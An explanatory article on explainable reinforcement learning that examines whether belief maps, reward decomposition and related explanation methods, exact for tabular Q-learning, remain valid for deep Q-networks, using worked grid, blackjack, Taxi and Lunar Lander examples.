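# Do explanations of reinforcement learning agents that work in small tabular problems still work for deep networks?

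## From a table of values to a neural network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A trained agent outputs actions, and sometimes a numerical score for each, but no reasons. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to supply these reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers from the field.

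Researchers developed many of these methods on problems small enough for the agent to store a separate number for each action in each situation. Such agents are called tabular, and some explanations of them are provably exact. The agents that people most want explained use neural networks instead, and the proofs do not cover them. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### A robot in nine squares

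For example, suppose a robot starts in the bottom-left square of a three-by-three grid, with a charger in the top-right. At each step the robot moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the charger, which ends the episode, and nothing for any other move.

The robot's square is the *state*, its move is the *action*, and the points are the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. A *discount factor*, written γ, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy.

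With γ at 0.9, the correct Q-values under the best policy are easy to calculate. The charger is four moves from the start, so its 10 points are discounted three times, and going up from the start has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.29. Going right has the same Q-value because that route is just as short. Going down hits the wall and wastes a step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 7.29, or about 6.56.

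The robot begins without any of these numbers. It has a table of 32 entries, one for each of four actions in the eight squares other than the charger's, and every entry starts at zero. *Q-learning*, the standard method for filling such a table, changes one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward the robot received, and s′ is the state it reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward its target, which is r plus the discounted value of the best next action.

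Let α be 0.5, and suppose the robot happens to move right from the top-middle square into the charger. The entry for "top middle, right" goes from 0 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. In a later episode, the robot moves right from the top-left square into the top-middle one. This move earns no reward, but the best entry in the top-middle square is now 5, so the target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The entry for "top left, right" goes from 0 to 2.25, still below its correct value of 9. With further visits, the entry next to the charger climbs toward 10, and the neighbouring entries approach their own correct values. Learning one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*.

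When a table holds a separate value for each state and action, Q-learning almost surely converges to the optimal Q-values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) restate this classical theorem in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*.

### One update, many values

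A table becomes impractical when there are many states. If the robot saw its surroundings through a camera, every distinct image would be a state, and the robot would almost never see the same one twice. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that takes in the state and outputs the values, using weights that can be adjusted. In deep reinforcement learning, the formula is a neural network. The best-known example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which is essentially Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A team at Google DeepMind built it to play Atari video games from the screen.

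A network has far fewer weights than there are states, so the states have to share them. Suppose two squares share a single weight w, the left square has the value w and the right square 2w, and the move from left to right gives no reward. If w is 10, the squares have values 10 and 20. The target for the left square is 0.9 × 20 = 18, an error of 8, and an update with α at 0.5 raises w to 14. In a table, the same update would change only the left square's value, and the error would fall to 4. Here it also raises the right square's value to 28, so the new target is 25.2 and the error grows to 11.2. If training repeats this move without also correcting the value of the right square, w grows by 40 per cent each time, without limit.

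When an update corrects one state's value by a fraction α of its error δ, the spillover changes another state's value by roughly α × δ × (g₁·g₂). Here g₁ and g₂ are the two states' gradients, which list how sensitive each state's value is to each weight, and the dot is the inner product. Table entries share no weights, so the inner product of their gradients is zero. In the example, the gradients are 1 and 2, so the right square's value jumped by 0.5 × 8 × (1 × 2) = 8 points. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) defines interference as an inner product of this kind.

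Interference can erase what an agent has learned. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a DQN agent that trains in one room and then in another. The longer it trained in the second room, the more it overwrote its values for the first, until its performance in the first room collapsed. Reinforcement learning is prone to interference because consecutive observations are similar, the states the agent visits change with its policy, and bootstrapping keeps changing the targets.

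*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out, however, that a network with no interference at all could not extrapolate to new states, and extrapolation is the reason for using a network.

Trained networks also differ in how closely they resemble a table. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures this with a matrix that records how much an update on each state changes the value of every state. The matrix for a table has non-zero entries only on the diagonal, while the matrix for a formula with one weight has identical rows. Agents trained with frequent rewards tended to have matrices resembling a table's. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* likewise found weak interference in agents that learn values by bootstrapping, and stronger interference in networks that learn a policy directly. So a trained value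 network may behave more like a table than its design suggests. The tabular proofs still do not cover such a network, because they assume that an update on one state has no effect on the values of other states.

### What the table guaranteed

The clearest loss in moving from a table to a neural network is the general guarantee of convergence. Most combinations of Q-learning and function approximation lack one, including DQN, as Lin and colleagues note. The risk of divergence comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping, and training on moves that the current policy would not choose. Textbooks call this combination the deadly triad, and DQN has all three parts. To stabilise training, its designers added a replay buffer, which stores past moves and feeds them back in random order, and a target network, an occasionally updated copy of the main network that supplies the targets.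 These made DQN stable enough to use, but Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still lists the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks among the pitfalls of practice.

Theorists long believed that Q-learning could diverge even with a linear formula, the simplest kind of approximation. But Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, build on a 2024 proof by Sean Meyn to show that the weights stay bounded if the agent explores with randomness that adapts to the size of the weights. This guarantee is weaker than the one they prove for a table, where the expected squared distance from the optimal values shrinks toward zero. For a linear formula, they show only that the expected squared size of the weights falls to within a fixed constant, and bounded weights can still give wrong values. Divergence also remains a concern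 without this kind of exploration. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes linear Q-learning as unstable in general and offers a provably stable variant that is correct up to the error of the approximation.

For deep networks, the results depend on stronger assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2023 theorem by Zhang and co-authors that DQN's largest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of stored moves. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many stored moves. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true Q-values. This is easy to arrange on the nine-square grid, but nobody can check it for a video game because the true Q-values are unknown.

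Moving to a network also loses the all-zero start, though this is a smaller loss. The robot's table began with 32 zeros, which can serve as the first step of a proof by induction. If an explanation agrees with the Q-values when everything is zero, and each update preserves the agreement, then the two always agree. Networks start from random weights because units that began identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use such an induction to justify their belief maps in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, and they state that random initialisation breaks its first step.

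Large problems also lack exact values to check against. On the grid, a person can confirm by hand that 7.29 is right, but in these problems the best available check is to run the agent many times and average the rewards it collects. This average is a noisy estimate that covers only the states tested, and it describes the agent's current policy, not the best possible one.

Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose four actions are each worth 5, and the current estimates are 4.6, 4.9, 5.2 and 5.3. The update rule takes the maximum, so the target contains 5.3 instead of 5, and the excess passes back to earlier states. This bias fades in a table as the estimates converge, but it may persist in a network, so an explanation of the network's Q-values may have to account for predicted rewards that the agent will never receive.

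### Predictions, heads and probes

A Q-value summarizes expected future reward in one number. From the robot's start, that number is 7.29 whether the robot takes the route along the left edge and the top or the one along the bottom and up the right side. An explanation must therefore predict something besides reward to distinguish the two routes.

The general tool for this is the *general value function*, a prediction of the discounted future total of any chosen quantity. Lin and colleagues define it for a list of features F, under a policy π, as the expected accumulation of F after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π:

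Q_F(s, a) = E[F(s₀, a₀) + γF(s₁, a₁) + γ²F(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

If F is the reward, the result is the ordinary Q-value. If F is 1 for every move and γ is 1, the result is the number of moves left, which is four for the robot and might represent battery use. Lin and colleagues suggest expected energy use, time in a particular region and future change in altitude. An agent can learn any of these by bootstrapping, as it learns Q-values, and using a network causes the same difficulties.

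Suppose F has one component for each state, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The prediction is then the expected discounted number of future visits to each state, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 as the *successor representation*. For a robot that goes up twice and then right twice, it is 1 for the start square, 0.9 for the square above it, 0.81 for the top-left square and 0.729 for the top-middle square. The robot receives the reward of 10 when it moves out of the top-middle square, so multiplying 0.729 by 10 recovers the 7.29. The route along the bottom gives the same total but passes through different squares.

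In a deep agent, some part of a network has to produce these predictions. An *explanation head* is an extra network or output that is trained with the agent and predicts something that explains its choices. It is a kind of auxiliary head, which is any output a designer adds beside the main task. The head's placement determines whether the agent's choices depend on its predictions. Yau and colleagues train a separate network alongside the agent and leave what the agent learns unchanged. Lin and colleagues compute the Q-value from the predictions, so the agent cannot choose an action without using them.

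A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher fits to the activations of a finished network, which are the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. To find out whether the robot's network carries information about its route, a researcher could record activations at the start square over many episodes and train a probe to predict from them whether the robot will pass through the centre. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose moves. To test whether it does, the researcher needs an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations, to see whether the robot's route changes as the probe predicts.

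### What explanations report

Saulières compares earlier surveys, finds no consensus on how to sort explanations of agents, and sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Sorting by what the explanations contain is more useful for studying the move from tables to networks.

Some explanations show what the agent responds to. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the choice of action, which for the robot might include the charger. Yau and colleagues object that such methods show what in the present situation drives an action but not what the agent expects the action to achieve. Other explanations describe that expectation, for example that the robot will follow the left edge and then the top. A third kind, the *contrastive explanation*, shows why the agent prefers one action to another. It has to account for the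 *action gap*, the difference between the two actions' Q-values. At the start square, the gap between up and down is 7.29 − 6.56, or about 0.73, and it comes from one wasted step.

Whether any of these methods still works with a neural network is four separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same method.

The proof depends on premises such as separate table entries and values that start at zero. If a premise fails, the theorem no longer applies, but the explanation may still be right. DQN itself learned to play Atari games without a general guarantee.

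The numbers in an explanation can be accurate in two senses. The explanation is faithful to the agent if it reports what the agent's own computation uses, and accurate about the future if its predictions match what happens when the agent acts. If an agent overestimates its rewards, a faithful account of its Q-values will repeat the mistake. The tolerable error depends on the action gap. If the robot's estimate for up is 0.4 too low and its estimate for down is 0.4 too high, its preference reverses, though each estimate is off by only about 6 per cent.

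A person can read the successor representation of one move on the grid because it fits in a drawing of nine squares. For an agent that sees through a camera, it would need an entry for every possible image, and a person could not read it even if it were perfectly accurate. Yau and colleagues concede that their method suits low-dimensional problems that are easy to draw, the same problems in which tables work well.

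A person might read the robot's forecast correctly and still predict its next move no better than someone who had only watched it for a few episodes. Finding out whether the explanation still helps takes an experiment that compares how well people with it and people without it can predict the agent's behavior or find a fault in the agent. A theorem or an error rate can't show this.

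## Belief maps: an explanation that is exact in a table

Belief maps are a good test of what happens to a proof when a network replaces the table, because the tabular proof is short enough to check by hand. Yau and colleagues proposed them to show what an agent expects to happen after it takes an action. They first argue that nobody can infer these expectations from the agent's Q-values.

### One number, two futures

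The argument uses a small branching problem. The agent first moves up or down, which earns nothing. On either branch, it then chooses between an action that earns 2 and one that earns 1. Without discounting, moving up and moving down both have a Q-value of 2. As with the robot's two equally short routes, we cannot tell from the Q-values which branch the agent will take.

Yau and colleagues state as a theorem that if a problem has more than one optimal policy, nobody can produce an explanation of this kind after training, because of "value ambiguity". Their proof is a single counterexample, as one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out. It supports the narrower claim that no method can recover the expected route from Q-values alone in every case.

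The example also depends on the observer having little information. Someone with the whole Q-table and a diagram of the branches could see that going up leads to a choice between 2 and 1, and that the agent would take the 2. Only the tie at the start would remain unresolved, and the agent breaks it arbitrarily, so there may be no settled plan to discover.

Even when Q-values aren't tied, they may not show which rewards an agent expects or when. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26, from a single late reward, and going down has one of 3.52, from a series of early rewards. Because a Q-value is the sum of the expected discounted rewards, nobody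 can recover the individual rewards from it.

### A second table, updated in step

The remedy is to record the missing information in belief maps while the agent learns. Each state-action pair (s, a) has its own map, H(s, a), with one entry for every pair in the problem. The entry is the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit that pair after taking action a in state s. The robot in the nine-square grid has 32 Q-values, so it needs 32 maps of 32 entries each, or 1,024 numbers.

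Each time Q-learning changes a Q-value, the method makes a matching change to the map:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′, so the first line is ordinary Q-learning. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 in the entry for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second line is the same update with a count of visits in place of the reward.

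As before, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot first moves right from the top-middle square into the charger. In a second episode, it moves right from the top-left square and then right again into the charger. In a third episode, it moves right from the top-left square again. The table lists these four updates. Its third and fourth columns show two entries of the map that each update changes.

| Move | Q-value | Entry for "top left, right" | Entry for "top middle, right" | Map times reward |
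|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle, right | 0 → 5 | 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Top left, right | 0 → 2.25 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.225 | 0.225 × 10 = 2.25 |
| Top middle, right | 5 → 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 |
| Top left, right | 2.25 → 4.5 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.225 → 0.45 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 |

The second update adds 0.5 × 1 to the entry for the robot's current move. The map for the next move already has 0.5 in the entry for "top middle, right". Discounting reduces this to 0.45, and the learning rate halves it to 0.225. Only the move into the charger earns a reward, so the Q-value is 0.225 × 10 = 2.25.

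The Q-value and the map agree after every update, although both are still far from correct. The correct Q-value for moving right from the top-left square is 9, and the correct entries are 1 and 0.9. After the second update, the map has 0.5 for the move the robot is making at that moment, even though that move is certain to happen. The 0.5 reflects only the learning rate and a single visit, so the early entries can't be read as probabilities.

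The idea of counting visits is older than belief maps. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives an almost identical update for the successor representation, which counts visits to states without separating the actions taken in them. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) credits White with a 1996 version that starts from a chosen action, and shows that multiplying its visit counts by the rewards gives the Q-value. That identity relates the true counts to the true Q-values of a fixed policy, but Yau and colleagues wanted it to hold also for an agent's estimates while it is still learning.

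### The proof and its conditions

A belief map is *consistent* with a Q-table if multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for that entry's state and action, then adding the products, gives the Q-value. In symbols, H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, where R is the table of rewards.

The proof is by induction. At the start every number in both tables is zero, so the equation holds. Now suppose it holds for every state and action before an update. Afterwards:

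new H(s, a)·R = (1 − α) × H(s, a)·R + α × [1(s, a)·R + γ × H(s′, a\*)·R]

= (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a\*)]

= new Q(s, a)

The first line multiplies the map's update by the rewards. The second replaces each product of a map and R with the matching Q-value, and replaces 1(s, a)·R with the reward for the current move. The last line is the Q-learning rule. The update doesn't change any other entry in either table, so the equation still holds everywhere. One line of the printed proof omits γ, which the update rule includes, but the argument works once γ is restored.

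Yau and colleagues prove the same result for two other learning methods, Monte Carlo control and double Q-learning. Monte Carlo control learns after each episode ends, from the rewards the agent received, so its belief map is built from the agent's actual visits. Double Q-learning keeps two Q-tables to reduce overestimation.

The proof rests on several conditions, and each can fail.

**The tables agree at the start.** Setting both tables to zero is the easiest way to ensure this, but any starting values with H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a) work. If the tables start with random numbers, the two sides of the equation differ at first. Each update then replaces the gap for one state and action with a weighted average of that gap and γ times the gap for the next state and action. With γ below 1 and enough visits to every entry, the gaps shrink toward zero. Yau and colleagues also note that a randomly initialized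 map converges eventually.

**Both updates use the same learning rate and discount factor.** If the map learned at a rate of 0.1 and the Q-table at 0.5, the robot's first update would give a Q-value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, but the value calculated from the map would be only 0.1 × 10 = 1.

**Both updates use the same best next action.** Ties are a partial exception, because if two next actions have equal Q-values, the map can follow either one and the total will still be right. But the two choices give different maps, and the agent may later break the tie the other way. A map made one step before the branching problem would therefore show whichever branch the tie-breaking rule selected, and checking the map against the theorem would not reveal the mistake.

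**The state and action must determine the reward.** Suppose the robot's charger is sometimes out of order, so that reaching it always ends the episode but earns 10 on one of the first two visits and nothing on the other. After both visits, the map's entry is 0.75 in either order, but the Q-value is 2.5 if the working charger came first and 5 if it came second. No single reward multiplied by 0.75 gives both Q-values.

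Yau and colleagues define the map for deterministic problems, but the proof still holds when the agent's moves have random outcomes, because both updates learn from the same observed next state.

The proof also relies on separate table entries, which a neural network does not have.

Consistency also guarantees little about the route. Only two of the robot's 32 moves earn a reward: right from the top-middle square and up from the middle-right one. The other 30 entries of every map are multiplied by zero, so scrambling them all would not affect consistency. They carry information only because the update rule trains each one to predict visits, using the same experience that trains the Q-values. Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically in each of their test environments that the maps and Q-values agreed. This check is useful for catching programming errors, but when rewards are rare it is weak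 evidence that the map shows the right route.

### What the maps showed in blackjack

In blackjack, a player tries to finish with a higher total than the dealer without going bust, which means exceeding 21. Yau and colleagues used a simplified version in which the player can only hit (take another card) or stick (stop). The deck is infinite, so counting cards gives no advantage. The agent's state consists of its own total, the dealer's visible card and whether it has an ace that it can count as 11.

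This game violates the condition on rewards, because sticking on 18 may win or lose depending on the dealer's other cards. Yau and colleagues solved the problem by adding four outcome states: a bust after hitting, and a win, draw or loss after sticking. The reward then depends only on the outcome state.

The added states also make the map easier to read. There is no discounting and every game has one outcome, so in a fully trained map the four outcome entries add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. Suppose the map for hitting has 0.5 for a win, 0.1 for a draw, 0.1 for a loss and 0.3 for going bust. If a win scores 1 and a loss or a bust scores −1, the Q-value is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.1. A map with 0.4 for a win, 0.3 for a draw, 0.3 for a loss and no chance of going bust has the same Q-value but describes a much more cautious way to play.

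The tabular agent trained for 500,000 games with a learning rate of 0.1. When its total was 10 and the dealer showed a 7, its map for hitting had one peak at 10, where every continuation starts, and another at 20. The second peak makes sense because tens and face cards all count as 10. Totals in between had lower entries because fewer sequences of cards pass through them. Yau and colleagues read the map as showing that the agent expects to keep hitting until its total is high.

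Yau and colleagues also compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored moves. In their example, the player has 7 and the dealer shows a 5. The badly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust after a hit, and they attribute its habit of sticking too early to this. No single card can take a total of 7 past 21, so the expected busts must come from later hits. The Q-value would show only that hitting looked unattractive, while the map shows a specific mistaken expectation that a developer could look for in the stored moves.

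### Two routes for a taxi

Taxi is a game in which a car on a grid with walls collects a passenger from one marked place and delivers them to another. Linköping University's *Foundations of AI and ML* gives the usual rewards as 20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and −1 for any other step. Yau and colleagues drew a tabular agent's belief map at successive points in an episode. Early maps overlaid several possible routes, including the outward and return journeys, and later ones narrowed to the shortest path to the destination.

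Yau and colleagues then made contrastive explanations by subtracting one action's map from another's, which shows the squares the agent expects to visit after only one of the two actions. They also took the smaller of the two entries for each square, which shows where the routes overlap. If the maps are consistent, multiplying their difference by the rewards gives exactly the action gap. But they rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so their pictures show where the routes differ but not how much each difference contributes to the gap.

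The printed Q-values show how well the agent had learned. The article gives the discount factor γ as 1, but its supplement gives 0.9. The printed values fit 0.9, whereas a γ of 1 would make every correct value in this game a whole number. With γ at 0.9, a route that delivers the passenger after n ordinary steps has a value of 30 × 0.9ⁿ − 10. Five steps give 7.7147, which is exactly the printed Q-value for the best action in the first example.

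That action was to drive east. The second-best action, driving south, had a Q-value of 7.0777, but Yau and colleagues describe the two routes as equally good, and the arithmetic supports this. Taxi's moves involve no chance, and its only positive reward comes with the delivery that ends the episode. Under these rules, a Q-value that starts at zero never rises above its correct value if that value is positive. The correct value for south is therefore at least 7.0777. A route even one step longer would be worth only 5.94, so the correct value must be 7.7147, which the agent had not finished learning. The maps showed two distinct routes, although the Q-values suggested that one was slightly worse.

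In another example, the best action was to drive north, with a Q-value of −2.3744, and the second-best was to drive east, with −5.204. Yau and colleagues call this a failure case, because driving east would leave the car stuck where it was. The car would lose 1 point and then be back in the same position, so the correct value for driving east is −1 + 0.9 × (−2.3744), or about −3.14. The gap between the two actions should therefore have been 0.76, but in the agent's table it was 2.83. The theorem applies in full to this small tabular game, so a consistent map reproduces the agent's gap. The map is faithful to the agent but overstates the true difference between the actions almost fourfold.

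The color intensity in the Taxi maps combines how likely the agent is to visit a position with how soon it would get there, although Saulières describes it as the agent's confidence that it will reach each position. A faint square may therefore mark a position the agent is unlikely to visit or one it will reach only later. With γ at 0.9, a visit that is certain to happen in seven steps counts for 0.48, the same as a 48 per cent chance of being there immediately.

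### Maps and simulations

A simpler way to find out what an agent will do is to run it. Two years before belief maps, *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposed explaining agents by forward simulation. The method needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. If none exists, a developer can train one alongside the agent.

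The user asks why the agent follows its policy instead of some alternative, such as going right until it hits a wall and then going up. The method turns the alternative into a second policy by raising the values of the actions the user asked about. This increase shrinks with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. The method simulates both policies, and trained classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to a trap". The explanation lists the consequences that occur under only one of the policies.

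In a pilot study, 82 people compared sample explanations of an agent that had to avoid traps, a forest and a monster. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions, and detailed explanations to brief ones. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the best single action may have been too obvious to need explaining in such a simple example. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the agent's behavior.

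A simulation and a belief map can differ for the same agent. Suppose someone blocks the top-middle square after the robot has finished training, and the robot still plans to go up and then right. An accurate simulation would show the robot pushing against the obstacle. The belief map would still have 0.729 for moving right from the blocked square, because the robot's Q-value of 7.29 depends on that future. The map is faithful to the agent, so it is needed to explain why the robot chose this route, but predicting whether the robot will reach the charger requires the simulation.

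Yau and colleagues list several other reasons for a mismatch. The environment may be random, the learning method may overestimate values, or the agent may have trained on an unrepresentative set of stored moves, as in the blackjack example. They found another reason in cartpole, a game in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The game has no randomness, so simulations from the same start always give the same result. But the tabular agent grouped the states of the cart and pole into only 162 categories, each covering many slightly different positions and speeds. Small differences grow quickly in this game, so the agent's belief map spread over many possible futures while the simulation followed one.

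The reviewers of Yau and colleagues' paper disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that simulating an agent was easy, and that belief maps added something only if an agent's expectations differed from what happens. That reviewer accepted that such cases can be engineered but wanted evidence that they arise in realistic settings, and the meta-reviewer asked for similar experiments. Another suggested testing the maps on an agent whose intentions were known in advance, or using a map to change an agent's behavior. The published blackjack comparison shows that a map can expose a mistaken expectation, but the agent's unusually poor training data made such a mistake likely.

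Each method also needs more computing or memory in larger problems. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that simulating several policies takes a lot of computing when there are many states. Belief maps take a lot of memory because their size grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. Taxi has 404 reachable states and six actions, so its Q-table needs 2,424 numbers, but its belief maps need almost 5.9 million. A problem with ten times as many states would need about 590 million. Yau and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce the maps, which avoids storing every entry but loses the guarantee of consistency.

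## The case that learned explanations carry over to deep agents

DQN plays Atari games well even though nobody has a general proof that it converges. Yau and colleagues reason that, even without such a proof for explanations, if a network can learn Q-values by reducing its prediction errors, a second network that follows a matching rule should be able to learn belief maps. This is reasonable, but they give little evidence for it. Methods that compute the Q-value from the explanation provide better evidence, because the two then agree whatever the network has learned.

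### A second network for belief maps

In the deep version of belief maps, the agent is an ordinary DQN and a separate network outputs the map. For each stored move, training adjusts the map network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target from the tabular update.

Yau and colleagues tried this on cartpole and Taxi. A map needs a finite list of states, so in cartpole they kept the tabular agent's 162 categories. The DQN receives the exact positions and speeds of the cart and pole, but the map network receives only the category. If the DQN would push left in one position and right in another within the same category, the map can only blend the two futures. In Taxi, the map network receives one of 500 numbered states and an action, and outputs one number for each state. Taxi's rewards also depend on the action, so a person would need to know what the agent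 does in each state before checking such a map against the Q-values.

The deep agent's pictures look much like those of the tabular agent. The contrastive maps are "noticeably fuzzier", but Yau and colleagues judge that they show similar intentions and conclude that the method works well in practice without its guarantee.

The paper gives no error figure for the deep maps. It compares Q-values with values recovered from maps only for tabular agents, so it is unclear whether the deep maps' fuzziness is small or large relative to the action gap. The paper warns that a map of a DQN could attribute the wrong intention to the agent, and that a developer might then make a harmful correction.

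Random starting weights are one obstacle to the guarantee. A more lasting one is that the errors of two networks with separate weights need not match.

### Building the Q-value from named rewards

Reward decomposition removes this obstacle by using the same predictions to choose actions and to explain them. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, describes an agent whose designer has split the reward into named types. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type and chooses the action with the highest total.

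The parts add up to the Q-value because the Q-value is computed as their sum. This holds even with random starting weights and after any amount of interference, whereas for belief maps the same result must be proved by induction over separate table entries. However, a correct total does not show that any single part is right.

In Erwig and colleagues' example, the agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid, and random lightning can end the episode. There are nine reward types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state the agent prefers moving right to moving up. Subtracting each reward type's value for "up" from its value for "right" gives a *reward-difference explanation*. Four types favour "up", by 0.20 in total, but the three largest advantages of "right" alone outweigh them, adding up to 0.22.

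Those three advantages are a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. When the alternative is moving left, one fruit is enough, because its advantage of 0.14 outweighs the disadvantages of about 0.12. Erwig and colleagues compared all pairs of actions and found that the vast majority of these explanations needed only one type.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) added a second list to show why each advantage is necessary. Suppose the three advantages were 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Without the smallest, they would total only 0.17, so the second list gives the fewest disadvantages that together exceed 0.17.

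They also found that the parts can be badly wrong if the agent learns them with the wrong update rule. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, updates each part as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that part alone. In a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its decomposed values showed why this happened. The part for gold was calculated as if the agent would later fetch the gold, and the part for treasure as if it would fetch the treasure, so the total described a future that the agent's actual policy never produced.

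The rule that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend first finds the next action with the highest total, a⁺, and then moves every part c toward its own reward plus its own discounted value for that action:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α × [r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

They prove that in a table each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, given the usual conditions for Q-learning. The usual proof requires every update to shrink the distance to the correct value in expectation. They show that the parts don't meet this requirement early in training, while the preferred actions are still changing, but do after a finite number of updates.

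In the cliff grid, the learned parts matched the exact values almost exactly. This confirms the rule but provides little evidence about deep networks, because the network tested was linear and received each position as a separate input, which effectively makes it a table.

Lunar Lander was a better test of the move to networks. In this game, the agent fires a rocket's engines to land safely. The network had a hidden layer of 64 units, and the agent learned to land consistently. Exact values were not available, but the explanations still revealed two problems.

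The first concerned shaping rewards, small bonuses and penalties that designers add to guide learning. Four of the eight reward types were shaping rewards, based on the rocket's angle, speed, distance from the pad and leg contact with the ground. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that these almost entirely determined the agent's choices, even close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

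The second problem was that an agent trained with the hybrid architecture had large positive values for reward types that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. The error was traced to the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. It produced small positive values early in training, which bootstrapping then amplified. A person can spot this kind of mistake without knowing the true value, because a sum of penalties can't be positive.

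Saulières counts ten works that explain an action by the rewards it should bring, many of which use reward decomposition. Reward decomposition explains little when there are few rewards. The robot in the nine squares has one reward, so the decomposition would have a single part, 7.29, which is the number that needed explaining.

### Predictions that a person chooses

Yau and colleagues suggest that belief maps could scale if they counted visits to human concepts instead of states. In chess, such a map might explain a move by showing that it will lead to a pinned knight. They did not build such a map, but Lin and colleagues built something close, the embedded self-prediction model.

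The model works in two stages. One network predicts a general value function for each feature that the designer has chosen, such as fuel use. A second network, the combining function C, turns those predictions into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

If the features are reward types and C is addition, this is reward decomposition. With other features and a non-linear C, the agent can base its choices on predictions that are not measured in reward.

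The design is circular, because the predictions describe the agent's own future behavior and that behavior depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues therefore train the two networks on separate errors. The combining network learns from the ordinary DQN target and treats the predictions as fixed inputs. The prediction network learns only from the features the agent encounters. If errors in the Q-value also adjusted the prediction network, its output for fuel use could stop predicting fuel use.

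The convergence proof covers a version that keeps the predictions in one table and the combining function in another. The predictions are continuous, so a rule sorts them into a finite number of bins, and each bin has one Q-value. The theorem requires several conditions beyond those of ordinary Q-learning.

The features and bins must be *Bellman sufficient*, meaning that if an update puts two state-action pairs in the same bin, they must also have the same updated Q-value. Suppose the robot's only feature is visits to the centre square, and its policy follows the edge of the grid. The prediction is zero both for moving up from the start and for moving right from the top-middle square, so both pairs fall in the same bin. But their Q-values are 7.29 and 10, so this feature is not Bellman sufficient.

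The bins must also be *locally consistent*, which means a small enough change in a prediction leaves it in the same bin. The target tables must also stay fixed long enough between updates. Under these conditions, the policy almost surely converges to the best one, and the predictions converge to within any chosen tolerance of the correct values. Lin and colleagues leave open whether a stronger result holds when the targets change after every move, as they do in standard Q-learning.

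These guarantees don't cover the neural version, but another one does. Lin and colleagues explain a preference by dividing the action gap among the features with *integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and co-authors introduced in 2017. The method follows a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one, and averages how sensitive C is to each prediction along that line. Multiplying each average by the change in that prediction gives the feature's contribution.

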